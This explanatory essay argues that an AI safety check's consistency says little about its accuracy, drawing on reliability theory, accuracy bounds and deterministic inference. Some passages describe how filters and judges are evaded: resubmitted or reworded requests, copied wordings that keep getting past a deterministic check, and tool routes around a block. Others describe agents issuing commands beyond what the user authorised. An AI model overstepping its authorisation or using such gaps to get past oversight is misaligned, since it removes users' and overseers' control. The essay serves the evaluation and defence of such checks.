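# Why the consistency of an AI safety check says little about whether it is correct

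## Safety checks, and the difference between consistent and correct

An AI safety check is an automatic procedure that takes a request, an answer or a proposed action and returns a verdict: safe or unsafe, allow or block. Companies put such checks around large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) because training alone does not make a model refuse everything it should. A check that runs inside a live product is usually called a guardrail. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes data such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to intervene to reduce the risk in them. Researchers also use the same kinds of procedure outside products, to score a model's answers in a test.

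Some vendors promise that their safety check always returns the same verdict on the same input. A buyer can easily mistake this promise of consistency for a promise of correctness. Psychologists and medical researchers had to distinguish the two long before language models existed, and their terms fit safety checks fairly well.

### The kinds of check and where they sit

The simplest check is a keyword or pattern rule. The software blocks any text that contains a listed word or matches a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row (probably a card number). Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, includes such a rule in Bedrock Guardrails, the set of checks it sells to companies building on language models. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a filter that checks both users' prompts and the model's responses against the list.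 A bank might use it to keep a competitor's name out of its chatbot's replies.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Developers collect thousands of texts, people label each one safe or unsafe, and a statistical model learns to tell the two apart. It can then flag "you'll regret this when I find you" as a threat, although none of those words would be on a list of banned words. The classifier never sees the policy that guided the labelling, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, so it has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common. Meta's Llama Guard, a well-known example, too classifies both users' messages and the model's replies. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama Guard and similar classifiers cover 6 to 14 harm categories.

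An LLM judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a text by applying a policy the operator has written in ordinary prose. In one of OpenAI's examples, the operator of a video-game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and have gpt-oss-safeguard apply it the same day, with no labelled examples. Researchers use judges heavily to score tests. A judge can also check a model's actions before they are carried out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, runs commands on a user's machine, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews the riskier commands before they run. If a user asks the assistant to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the second model should block the command, because the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic calls this second model a classifier, but it counts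 here as an LLM judge because it is a language model working from a written prompt. The distinction between the two is not sharp, since Llama Guard also accepts a custom list of categories in its prompt.

Rule engines and logic solvers work from a policy that people or software have already turned into formal conditions. For example, a policy might require a manager's approval for refunds above $500. When an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools, such as a payment system) tries to issue a refund, the engine compares the amount with 500, looks up whether an approval exists, and allows or blocks the call. AWS sells an engine that evaluates each agent's request in this way before it reaches the tool. A logic solver can do something similar for text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a product in which language models translate a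 chatbot's answer into logical statements, and formal logic then establishes whether those statements contradict the customer's policy. This check runs after the model has produced its answer and only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to withhold the answer.

Real products combine several kinds of check. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists exact-match word filters, harm classifiers and logic checks as options in a single product. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to a slower model that reasons about the policy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a mechanical rejection should override an LLM's approval, and never the reverse. So when a vendor calls a product deterministic, it is worth asking which layer they mean.

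### Why a vocabulary for tests fits

Reliability and validity are terms from twentieth-century psychological testing, which developed to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as numerical ability or anxiety. The tester has to define the attribute, which psychologists call a construct, and then infer it from answers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, recommend the field's methods for measuring AI systems. In a safety check, the AI does the measuring instead. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compares a judge that marks answers against a checklist to the marker of an exam. The checklist corresponds to the exam, and the answer corresponds to the person sitting it.

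Harmfulness is a construct in this sense. A frightened parent and a poisoner might both ask, "How much bleach is dangerous to swallow?"

The terms for counting errors come from medicine, where researchers evaluate a diagnostic test by comparing its results with the best available diagnosis. A safety check is like a blood test in that somebody acts on the result before anyone knows whether it is correct. The comparison is limited because people reword requests to get past a filter, while patients don't alter their blood to change a test result.

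### Reliability and determinism

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. It has several forms because there are several ways to repeat a measurement.

One way to test consistency is to repeat the measurement exactly, which psychologists call test–retest reliability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines the equivalent for LLM judges as the extent to which a fixed judge, given identical responses, returns the same verdict across runs. Verdicts can vary because language models commonly pick their words partly at random, so a judge may block a request on one run and pass it on the next. A simple measure is self-agreement, the share of items that get the same verdict in two runs of the same check. If 970 of 1,000 requests get the same verdict twice, self-agreement is 97%.

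Another way to test consistency is to change the wording and keep the meaning. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) takes this idea, called parallel-forms reliability, from questionnaires and applies it to language models. A check that is supposed to respond to content should give the same verdict on "How do I pick a lock?" and "How can I open a lock without its key?" It may not always do so, since Wang and colleagues note that even reversing the order of the questions can substantially alter a language model's responses.

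Consistency can also be measured between different raters, such as two doctors reading one X-ray or two LLM judges reading one answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) distinguishes the self-consistency of a single judge from the cross-consistency of several. The distinction matters because a judge can agree with itself perfectly while disagreeing with every other judge. Agreement across repeated runs is generally a poor substitute for the other forms of consistency. Zhu's guide for practitioners lists it as a tempting but wrong way to test whether a judge's decisions depend on how its instructions are phrased, because it measures only the randomness in how the model generates its output.

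Determinism is the limiting case of exact repetition, in which exactly the same input, under the same version and settings, always yields the same output. Keyword rules and rule engines are ordinarily deterministic, and engineers can make language models deterministic or nearly so. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* uses the word more narrowly, for layers whose behaviour comes from configuration and code rather than from a model's judgment. That usage would exclude an LLM with its randomness switched off, which the definition here includes. Because the definition covers only exact repeats, a deterministic check may pass one of the two lock questions and block the other every time.

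### Validity and systematic error

If the first centimetre of a tape measure has snapped off, every reading is a centimetre too long. Someone who measures a table with it five times will get the same wrong length each time, and so will a friend who borrows the tape. An error that recurs in the same way each time is called a systematic error. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal it, because only random error, such as that from an unsteady hand, makes the readings differ. To find the systematic error, one has to compare the tape with an undamaged one.

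Software can have the same fault. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written customer-service policies into fixed rules for an agent's tool calls. One clause told the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until authentication had taken place, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could get past it. Another rule was well formed but refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in recorded runs where the agent had completed its task. Despite these faults, a gate that enforced either rule would have been perfectly deterministic. Yu and colleagues built their system to catch such rules before anyone relies on them, and it flagged both.

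LLM judges can also err mostly in one direction. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, mark short science answers against checklists. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were absent and missed only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. One round of marking can't prove that the model would repeat these errors, but purely random errors would be unlikely to cluster this much.

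The broken tape lacks validity, which is the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a verdict or score measures what it is said to measure, for a stated use. The stated use is part of the definition because a check can be valid for one use and not for another. A profanity filter may work well for keeping a children's game polite but be useless for checking whether a chatbot gives out advice on weapons.

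One form of evidence for validity is content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its target or only the part that is easy to measure. Pitis and colleagues estimate that MyCity, New York City's official chatbot, was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules, and a classifier with a dozen harm categories would not cover most of them. Logic solvers can have similar gaps. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the check may find the statement valid because its logic is sound but omits the relevant fact. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines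 the policy.

Construct validity is how far the verdicts respond to the harm itself rather than to something that accompanies it. A filter on the word "kill" responds to the word, so it will block a programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process. Theorists divide construct validity more finely, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reproduces a list of six components. Criterion validity is how well the verdicts match or predict something independent of the check. This can be a later outcome or a reference standard, which is the best available determination of which items are harmful, such as blinded expert review. Criterion validity is the form of validity that can be most directly expressed in numbers.

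### Verdict against truth

Suppose a check has processed 1,000 requests, and that experts who did not see its verdicts have decided which of them were harmful. These figures are invented:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Check lets it pass | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all items that are truly harmful, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that the check lets pass, here 855 of 950, or 90%, so the false-alarm rate is 10%.

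Positive predictive value, calculated across the top row instead of down a column, is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful. Here it is 40 of 135, or about 30%. About seven in ten flags are therefore false, even though the check correctly handles nine in ten harmless requests. This happens because harmless requests are so numerous that a tenth of them outnumber all the harmful ones. If half of the 1,000 requests had been harmful, the same sensitivity and specificity would have produced 400 true flags and 50 false ones, for a predictive value of 89%.

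Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't show most of this. The check in the table gets 895 of 1,000 right. A check that let everything through would get 950 right, even though it would catch nothing.

Anthropic has published real figures of this kind for the judge in Claude Code. The full pipeline missed 17% of 52 real commands that had gone beyond what the user authorised (a sensitivity of 83%) and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees (a specificity of 99.6%). The two sets of data were collected separately, and the 52 commands were picked out by hand, so the figures don't show how prevalent such commands are in live use. Predictive value can't be calculated without that prevalence.

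Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command while working through a series of permission prompts. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. This compares only sensitivity, because every planted command was dangerous and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

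The check was also steadier than the testers. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat regardless of session length. That steadiness is useful in a reviewer, but it is a separate finding from the 89%, which Anthropic could calculate only because it knew the planted commands were dangerous. Similarly, a vendor who runs a check twice on the same 1,000 requests and gets identical verdicts has learned that the check is consistent on those requests. That result doesn't belong in the table of verdict against truth, because it doesn't show which verdicts were correct.

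## The arithmetic: perfect repeatability is compatible with any error rate

If a check returns identical verdicts in two runs, its verdicts contain little random error. How much this implies about the share of correct verdicts can be calculated exactly, and part of the algebra dates from 1904.

### Why reliability does not reveal a constant bias

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats every observed score as a sum of two parts:

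observed score = true score + random error

*Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* gives the example of students who report their ages but, for privacy, first flip a coin and add a year for heads or subtract one for tails. Every answer is wrong, but after ten rounds each student's average answer will be quite close to their real age because the errors roughly cancel.

Now suppose that every student also subtracts five years from their age. A 20-year-old answers 14 or 16, and the average settles at 15. The theory defines the true score as the average over endless repetitions of a measurement, which here is 15, so the five-year bias becomes part of the "true" score instead of counting as error.

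In this theory, reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. If the students' ages have a variance of 4 and the coin adds a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. Subtracting five from every answer changes neither variance, so reliability stays at 0.8. If the students stop flipping coins but keep subtracting five years, reliability rises to 1, the maximum, even though every answer is five years too low.

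Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2003) point out in *Validity and Truth* that, because a test's true score is defined as its expected score, every conceivable test measures its own true score perfectly. If "intelligence" meant only the true score on a particular IQ test, that test would be valid by definition. Saying anything useful about validity therefore requires a variable from outside the test. A safety check's true score is its own long-run average verdict, which is defined without reference to whether the request is harmful.

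### The ceiling on validity

The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error weakens the correlation between two measures. Let x be the scores from a check and y the scores from a reference standard, with reliabilities r_xx and r_yy. If the random errors in x and y are unrelated, the observed correlation is

r_xy = (correlation between the true scores) × √(r_xx · r_yy)

A correlation can't be larger than 1 in size, so

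|r_xy| ≤ √(r_xx · r_yy)

If we measure validity as the correlation with a reference, its ceiling is the square root of the check's reliability times the square root of the reference's reliability. With a reliability of 0.81 for the check and 0.64 for a panel of experts, the ceiling is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, even if the two sets of true scores match perfectly. Noise in the reference lowers the ceiling just as noise in the check does, but sometimes the reference has very little noise. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares LLM judges with nine human annotators, whose ratings had a reliability of 0.996, so a noise-free judge could have reached a correlation of 0.998.

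The inequality gives no floor because reliability doesn't measure the other factor, the correlation between the true scores. When both reliabilities equal 1, the observed correlation equals the true-score correlation, which can be anything from −1 to 1. A check that flagged every harmless request and no harmful ones would have a correlation of −1 with the truth and could still be perfectly reliable.

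### The range of accuracy for a yes/no check

Most safety checks return a verdict rather than a graded score, so self-agreement is easier to work with than a correlation. For each item i, let a_i be the chance that the check gives the correct verdict. Suppose also that runs are independent given the item, meaning that the outcome of one run has no influence on the next. Two runs agree if both are right, which has probability a_i², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a_i)². Self-agreement, s, is therefore the mean over all items of

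a_i² + (1 − a_i)²

Two identical mistakes raise this figure exactly as much as two correct verdicts do.

To find what s implies about accuracy, write d_i = 2a_i − 1. This number is −1 for an item the check always gets wrong, 0 for a coin toss and 1 for an item it always gets right. Agreement on the item becomes (1 + d_i²)/2, so the mean of d_i² is 2s − 1. Squaring is a convex function, which means that the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. The mean of d_i must then lie between −√(2s − 1) and √(2s − 1). Converting back from d_i to a_i gives the limits on mean accuracy:

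(1 − √(2s − 1))/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2s − 1))/2

A check reaches either limit when a_i is the same for every item, and mixtures of items produce the values in between.

| Self-agreement | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 94% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 97% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

The range of possible accuracy widens as a check becomes more consistent. A check with 50% self-agreement amounts to a coin toss on every item, so it is right half the time. Each gain in self-agreement raises the highest possible accuracy and lowers the lowest possible accuracy by the same amount.

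The 94% in the table comes from *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotyping in language models. The study ran an LLM judge twice over 200 responses with its randomness setting at zero, and the judge gave 188 of them the same stereotype label both times. Leaving aside the sampling error in 200 responses, that result alone is compatible with a judge that is wrong 97% of the time. Two of the researchers also labelled 150 responses by hand and compared their labels with the judge's.

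Nobody is likely to sell a check that is right only 3% of the time, since a developer who read a few dozen verdicts would notice. But then the reassurance comes from reading the verdicts. Consistency does set a floor on accuracy if we assume that the check is right at least half the time on every item. Each d_i then lies between 0 and 1, so d_i is at least as large as d_i², and accuracy can't be lower than s. Under this assumption, a self-agreement of 94% would guarantee an accuracy of at least 94%. People who take consistency as a good sign may be reasoning roughly this way. But the assumption excludes every item the check usually gets wrong, and those are the items that concern a buyer worried about systematic error.

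Language models do make some errors consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original mistake. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

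Methods that treat disagreement between samples as a sign of error work poorly on errors that a model repeats consistently. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to science questions, one such method scored 0.88 at separating inconsistent errors from correct answers, but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tested were answering questions, not performing safety checks, and they are now old. Still, the pattern suggests that improving a model may remove mainly the errors that repetition would expose.

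### A check that always answers "safe"

The extreme case is a line of code that returns "safe" for every input. It gives the same verdict on every run and every rewording of a request, and two copies of it never disagree, so it would pass any reliability test that only counts matching verdicts. Yet it misses every unsafe request (0% sensitivity) and clears every safe one (100% specificity).

The check's accuracy is 1 minus the proportion of requests that are harmful, so it would score 95% on the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 50% on a balanced test set, and 0% on a set of only harmful requests. The check can therefore produce every accuracy in the bottom row of the table without changing, depending on the requests it is given.

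*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that always gives the same verdict to "a thermometer welded to a fixed reading". The paper describes a judge by two probabilities. Invariance is the chance that the verdict stays the same after an edit that should make no difference, and responsiveness (which the paper calls construct sensitivity) is the chance that it changes after an edit that alters the correct answer. The constant judge scores 1 on invariance and 0 on responsiveness. The paper proves that any combination of the two values is possible, so even perfect invariance doesn't guarantee any responsiveness.

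Averaging the two numbers doesn't solve the problem. The constant judge and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit both average 0.5, so any threshold that passes one also passes the other. A vendor's robustness test that consists entirely of harmless rewordings is worse, because the constant judge gets a perfect score on it.

### Running the check again

Suppose a random check misses each harmful request with probability 10% and falsely flags each harmless one with probability 10%. An operator runs it three times and blocks the request if any run flags it. A harmful request now gets through only if all three runs miss it, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. But a harmless request must also pass all three runs, which has probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, so the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 27.1%.

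If a deterministic check has the same error rates, running it three times still misses 10% of the harmful requests and blocks 10% of the harmless ones, so the extra runs only cost money. Similarly, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes that a safety classifier on its own recovers none of the unsafe items it has passed, "by construction".

The 0.1% figure is a best case, because it requires every harmful request to have the same 10% chance of slipping through. Suppose that out of 1,000 harmful requests, the check always misses 80, misses another 200 one time in ten, and never misses the other 720. The average miss rate is still 10%. Running the check three times would still let through all of the 80 and, on average, 0.2 of the 200, for a miss rate of about 8%.

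*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), written for NASA, gives the general rule for how often programs written independently to one specification fail together. Engineers hoped this would be rare, so that a majority vote among the programs would be safe. For each input, some share of programmers would write a program that fails on it. The chance that two programs fail together is the average of the square of that share across inputs. This exceeds the product of their separate failure rates by the variance of the share, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. The same algebra applies to repeated runs of one check, with the share of programmers replaced by the chance that a run fails on a given input.

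The errors of LLM judges seem to be far from independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) formed juries from copies of a single model and measured the correlation between their errors on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for juries of Qwen3 models, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. If a safety check missed 10% of harmful requests and its errors were correlated at 0.944, running it three times and blocking on any alarm would still miss 9.2% of harmful requests, under the statistical model that the study used for its juries. At a correlation of 0.664, the three runs would miss 5.7%.

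More data from the same judge doesn't remove its bias either. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) counted how many verdicts a judge needs before it reliably picks the same winner as human voters, over 23 pairs of AI systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, whereas human votes took 50 or more on eight. GPT-6 Luna never reliably picked the human voters' winner on 16 pairs, at any sample size tested. On some of those pairs its preferences may have been too evenly split to give a reliable winner, but on others it preferred the other system, and more verdicts would only confirm that preference.

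A different check is more likely to help than another run of the same one. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends the work of Eckhardt and Lee, shows that developing software versions by diverse methods lowers the chance that they fail together. *CyclicJudge* (2026) argues that reducing a judge's systematic bias takes several judges, because the bias doesn't average out over more test scenarios or generated answers.

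### Submitting the request again

Attackers can repeat things too. If a random check misses a harmful request with probability 10%, someone who submits it ten times gets past at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A deterministic check either passes that request every time or never does. For 1,000 harmful requests, each submitted ten times, the two checks compare as follows:

| | Random check | Deterministic check |
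|---|---|---|
| Successful submissions, out of 10,000 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests that succeed at least once | about 651 | 100 |
| Requests that succeed all ten times | practically none | 100 |

Both checks let through a tenth of the submissions, but the deterministic check's misses all fall on the same 100 requests instead of being spread over all 1,000. This is an advantage if one success can do the damage and attackers resubmit the same text. The advantage shrinks if they reword the request, since ten wordings, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, bring the chance of at least one success back to 65%. A wording that gets past a deterministic check also keeps working for anyone who copies it until someone changes the check.

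The averages in the table are equal by assumption, but removing the randomness from a real judge may also change its average. If the judge now always gives what used to be its most common verdict, it will never miss a request it used to miss 10% of the time, but it will always miss one it used to miss 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy could rise or fall. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a majority vote over three random runs matched human judgments better than a single run did on average, but both models in the comparison did worse with random sampling switched off.

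### Is reliability a precondition of validity?

Psychologists often say that a test can't be valid unless it is reliable, and some researchers apply this to LLM judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes evaluating a judge in two phases. The first checks that its scores are stable and contain little measurement error, and only judges that pass are compared with humans in the second.

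The claim is true for single verdicts, and the bounds on accuracy quantify it. Rearranged, they show that a check with accuracy A must have a self-agreement of at least A² + (1 − A)². A check that is 99% accurate must therefore agree with itself at least 98.02% of the time. If a buyer measures a self-agreement of 90%, then, sampling error aside, accuracy is no higher than 94.7%, and the buyer can reject a vendor's claim of 99% without labelling any items. Testing consistency first makes sense because it takes little effort and can rule a check out, although it can't show that a check is accurate.

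However, the claim doesn't hold for every component of a procedure. If a check is right 70% of the time on each item, two runs agree only 58% of the time, yet a majority vote over enough independent runs would get nearly every item right. Similarly, none of the students with the coins gives the correct answer, but their average is nearly exact. Combining repeated answers reduces random error but not systematic error. The verdict that somebody acts on has to be reliable, but it may be a vote among many unreliable ones.

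The choice of reliability figure also matters. The two-phase proposal treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and a low value as a sign that the model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient depends partly on how varied the samples are. On a related coefficient, KR-20, which measures how well the lines of a checklist agree with one another, Zhu's judge of science answers scored 0.5223 and the error-free answer key scored 0.5231, so a perfect judge would have failed a rule requiring 0.7.

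In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, the average KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Purely random errors at the judge's measured rates would have given an average KR-20 of 0.470, but the judge's actual errors clustered by question and within answers, which raised it to 0.522.

### The attenuation paradox

This type of reliability is called internal consistency. In the 1940s, psychologists found that increasing it, by making a test's items agree more closely, can make the whole test less valid. Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954 and concluded that "Reliability is paradoxical" (quoted in Engelhard, 1993, *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*).

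In an extreme case, an exam has 100 equally difficult questions that correlate perfectly with one another. Anyone who can answer one can answer all of them, so the only possible scores are 0 and 100. The exam is perfectly consistent, but it sorts people into only two groups and can't show differences within either group. Less consistent questions would spread people's scores out along the scale.

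In *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items*, Tucker (1946) calculated that scores on a 100-item test of a normally distributed ability track that ability most closely when the correlation between items is below 0.3. On Tucker's assumptions, if half the population can answer each question, a correlation of 0.2 between items gives an internal consistency of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.97 between score and ability. Raising the correlation between items to 1 raises internal consistency to 1 but lowers the correlation between score and ability to 0.80. The ceiling on validity still holds, but the test falls further below it.

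Test theorists disagreed about how much the attenuation paradox mattered. Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* reports that Tucker accepted it in theory but thought it safer in practice for item reliabilities to be too high. Lord (1954) replied to Loevinger in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* that the paradox still occurs with a better measure of validity, but over a smaller range. He also argued that people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real tests. Lord thought the basic question is how well a test discriminates for a specified decision about a specified person.

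By that standard, the paradox is a minor concern for a check that only allows or blocks. If all its checklist lines switch from "safe" to "unsafe" at the right level of harm, the check loses nothing when they agree perfectly. The paradox matters more when an operator uses the total score to rank requests by severity, for example to decide which ones a human should read first. A developer can also damage a checklist by deleting the lines that disagree with the rest. If nine lines about weapons agree with each other and one line about self-harm doesn't, deleting the self-harm line will probably raise internal consistency, but the checklist will no longer cover self-harm.

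## How a check is made deterministic, and what that guarantees

An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same request because software picks the words of its answer partly at random, and because the arithmetic behind that choice can vary slightly between runs. Engineers can now remove both kinds of variation. This makes a check much easier to audit and test, but it doesn't correct the mistakes the model learned in training.

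### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. Suppose a judge gives "unsafe" a probability of 60% and "safe" 40%. If the software picks at random using those probabilities, it will block the request in about six runs out of ten.

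A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities as they are. At temperature 0, it always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), so the judge in the example should answer "unsafe" every time. Another method is to keep the random draw but fix its seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The judge then repeats its verdict, although which verdict it repeats may depend on the seed.

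Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often language models flip between refusing and answering a request, and found an average flip rate of 19.4% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0.

The remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

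Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) gives the same result to the last bit. It wouldn't if the order varied because the chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, as many engineers assumed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a different explanation.

The usual cause is that a server processes several people's requests together, as a batch, because this is faster. The small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch. A request may therefore get slightly different logits when the server processes it with three others than with thirty. No step is random, but the result looks random to users because they can't see or control how busy the server is.

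Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single difference can change the rest of the text.

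A verdict is shorter than a biography, so it has fewer chances to diverge. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that batching changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens at temperature 0 across five models, and that much of the risk lay where the two top-scoring tokens were nearly tied. A judge that answers in one word should therefore change its verdict mainly on borderline requests, while one that writes out its reasoning first can diverge at more points.

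In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) gave three small models the same prompts in different batches and looked for changes that matter to safety. Automatic scoring found that the safety label changed in 0.51% of cases. A manual review of 63 apparent flips found only 17 real ones, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Most of the others came from scoring errors, such as treating a reworded refusal as a change of decision. A flip rate that nobody has checked by hand may therefore be too high.

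### Removing the variation

Thinking Machines solved this by writing batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones, or 42 after some optimisation.

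This slowdown can affect users who don't need determinism. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required deterministic output, the server had to use the slower kernels for the whole batch, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates all tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size only for requests that need determinism. If a recomputed token differs, the software goes back to the last match and continues from there.

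Other designs keep the usual kernels and standardise the batches. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding and scheduling, which works because most kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch size and lets the contents of the other requests vary. It doesn't guarantee the same result at a different batch size, so anyone reproducing a verdict needs to know the original size.

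The hardware and software versions have to stay fixed as well. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform that runs models with fixed seeds, drivers and chips. Digital fingerprints of the output all matched over 10,000 runs on Nvidia's H100 chips, but none matched between the H100 and the older A100. The fingerprints covered the logits as well as the words, and the logits differed by only about 0.0000001. Many of the answers may therefore have read the same on both chips.

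A product's "deterministic mode" may cover only some sources of variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They varied the batch, how the server divided a long prompt, and whether it reused work from an earlier request. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode produced matching logits in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both programs produced mismatches in every category, although a mismatch in the logits need not change the words. The engine Qin and colleagues built matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they formally proved that its scheduling and kernels preserve the result.

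Qin and colleagues define determinism as identical logits for the same prompt, model, configuration and random state. They add that a system can meet this definition even when its outputs differ from those the model is supposed to produce.

These methods make a model's output repeatable, but they don't change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine which token scores highest. If a judge has learned to pass any request for a poison's lethal dose that mentions a hospital, these methods will make it pass those requests every time.

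Kadadekar's last experiment used 55 test cases selected because their labels had changed before. The labels of 22 changed again on the usual kernels, and none changed on batch-invariant ones. The experiment counted label changes, not unsafe answers. A model that used to alternate between refusing a harmful prompt and answering it will now do the same thing every time, which may be to answer it.

### Four promises

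The word "deterministic" can cover four different promises about a check:

| Promise | What could break it |
|---|---|
| Identical input gets identical output | A random draw or a change in batch size |
| A reworded request gets the same verdict | A check that responds to wording |
| The verdict stays the same after an update | New weights, rules or hardware |
| The model can't override a block | A route to the tool that bypasses the check |

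Determinism as defined earlier doesn't guarantee the second promise, only the first, as the two questions about picking a lock showed. A check that kept the second promise would also be deterministic, because if it gave every wording of a request the same verdict on every run, it would do so for any single wording, even if the text of its explanation varied.

Determinism also applies to one version of a check at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that verdicts will stay the same after an update. A buyer shouldn't want all of them to, since correcting an error means changing at least one verdict.

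Whether the model can override a block depends on how engineers connect the check to the rest of the product, not on whether the check is deterministic. A classifier with random errors can be given the power to stop any payment, while a deterministic solver may only report its findings, as the logic checks AWS sells do.

A deterministic component doesn't make the system deterministic. Bray, Green and colleagues (2026), in *From Question to Evidence*, point out that if a model can choose between two deterministic procedures, the result may depend on which it chooses. The same problem arises when a rule engine gets its facts from a language model. The engine always treats an amount of $400 the same way, but the model may read $400 on one run and $4,000 on the next.

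### What repeatability is good for

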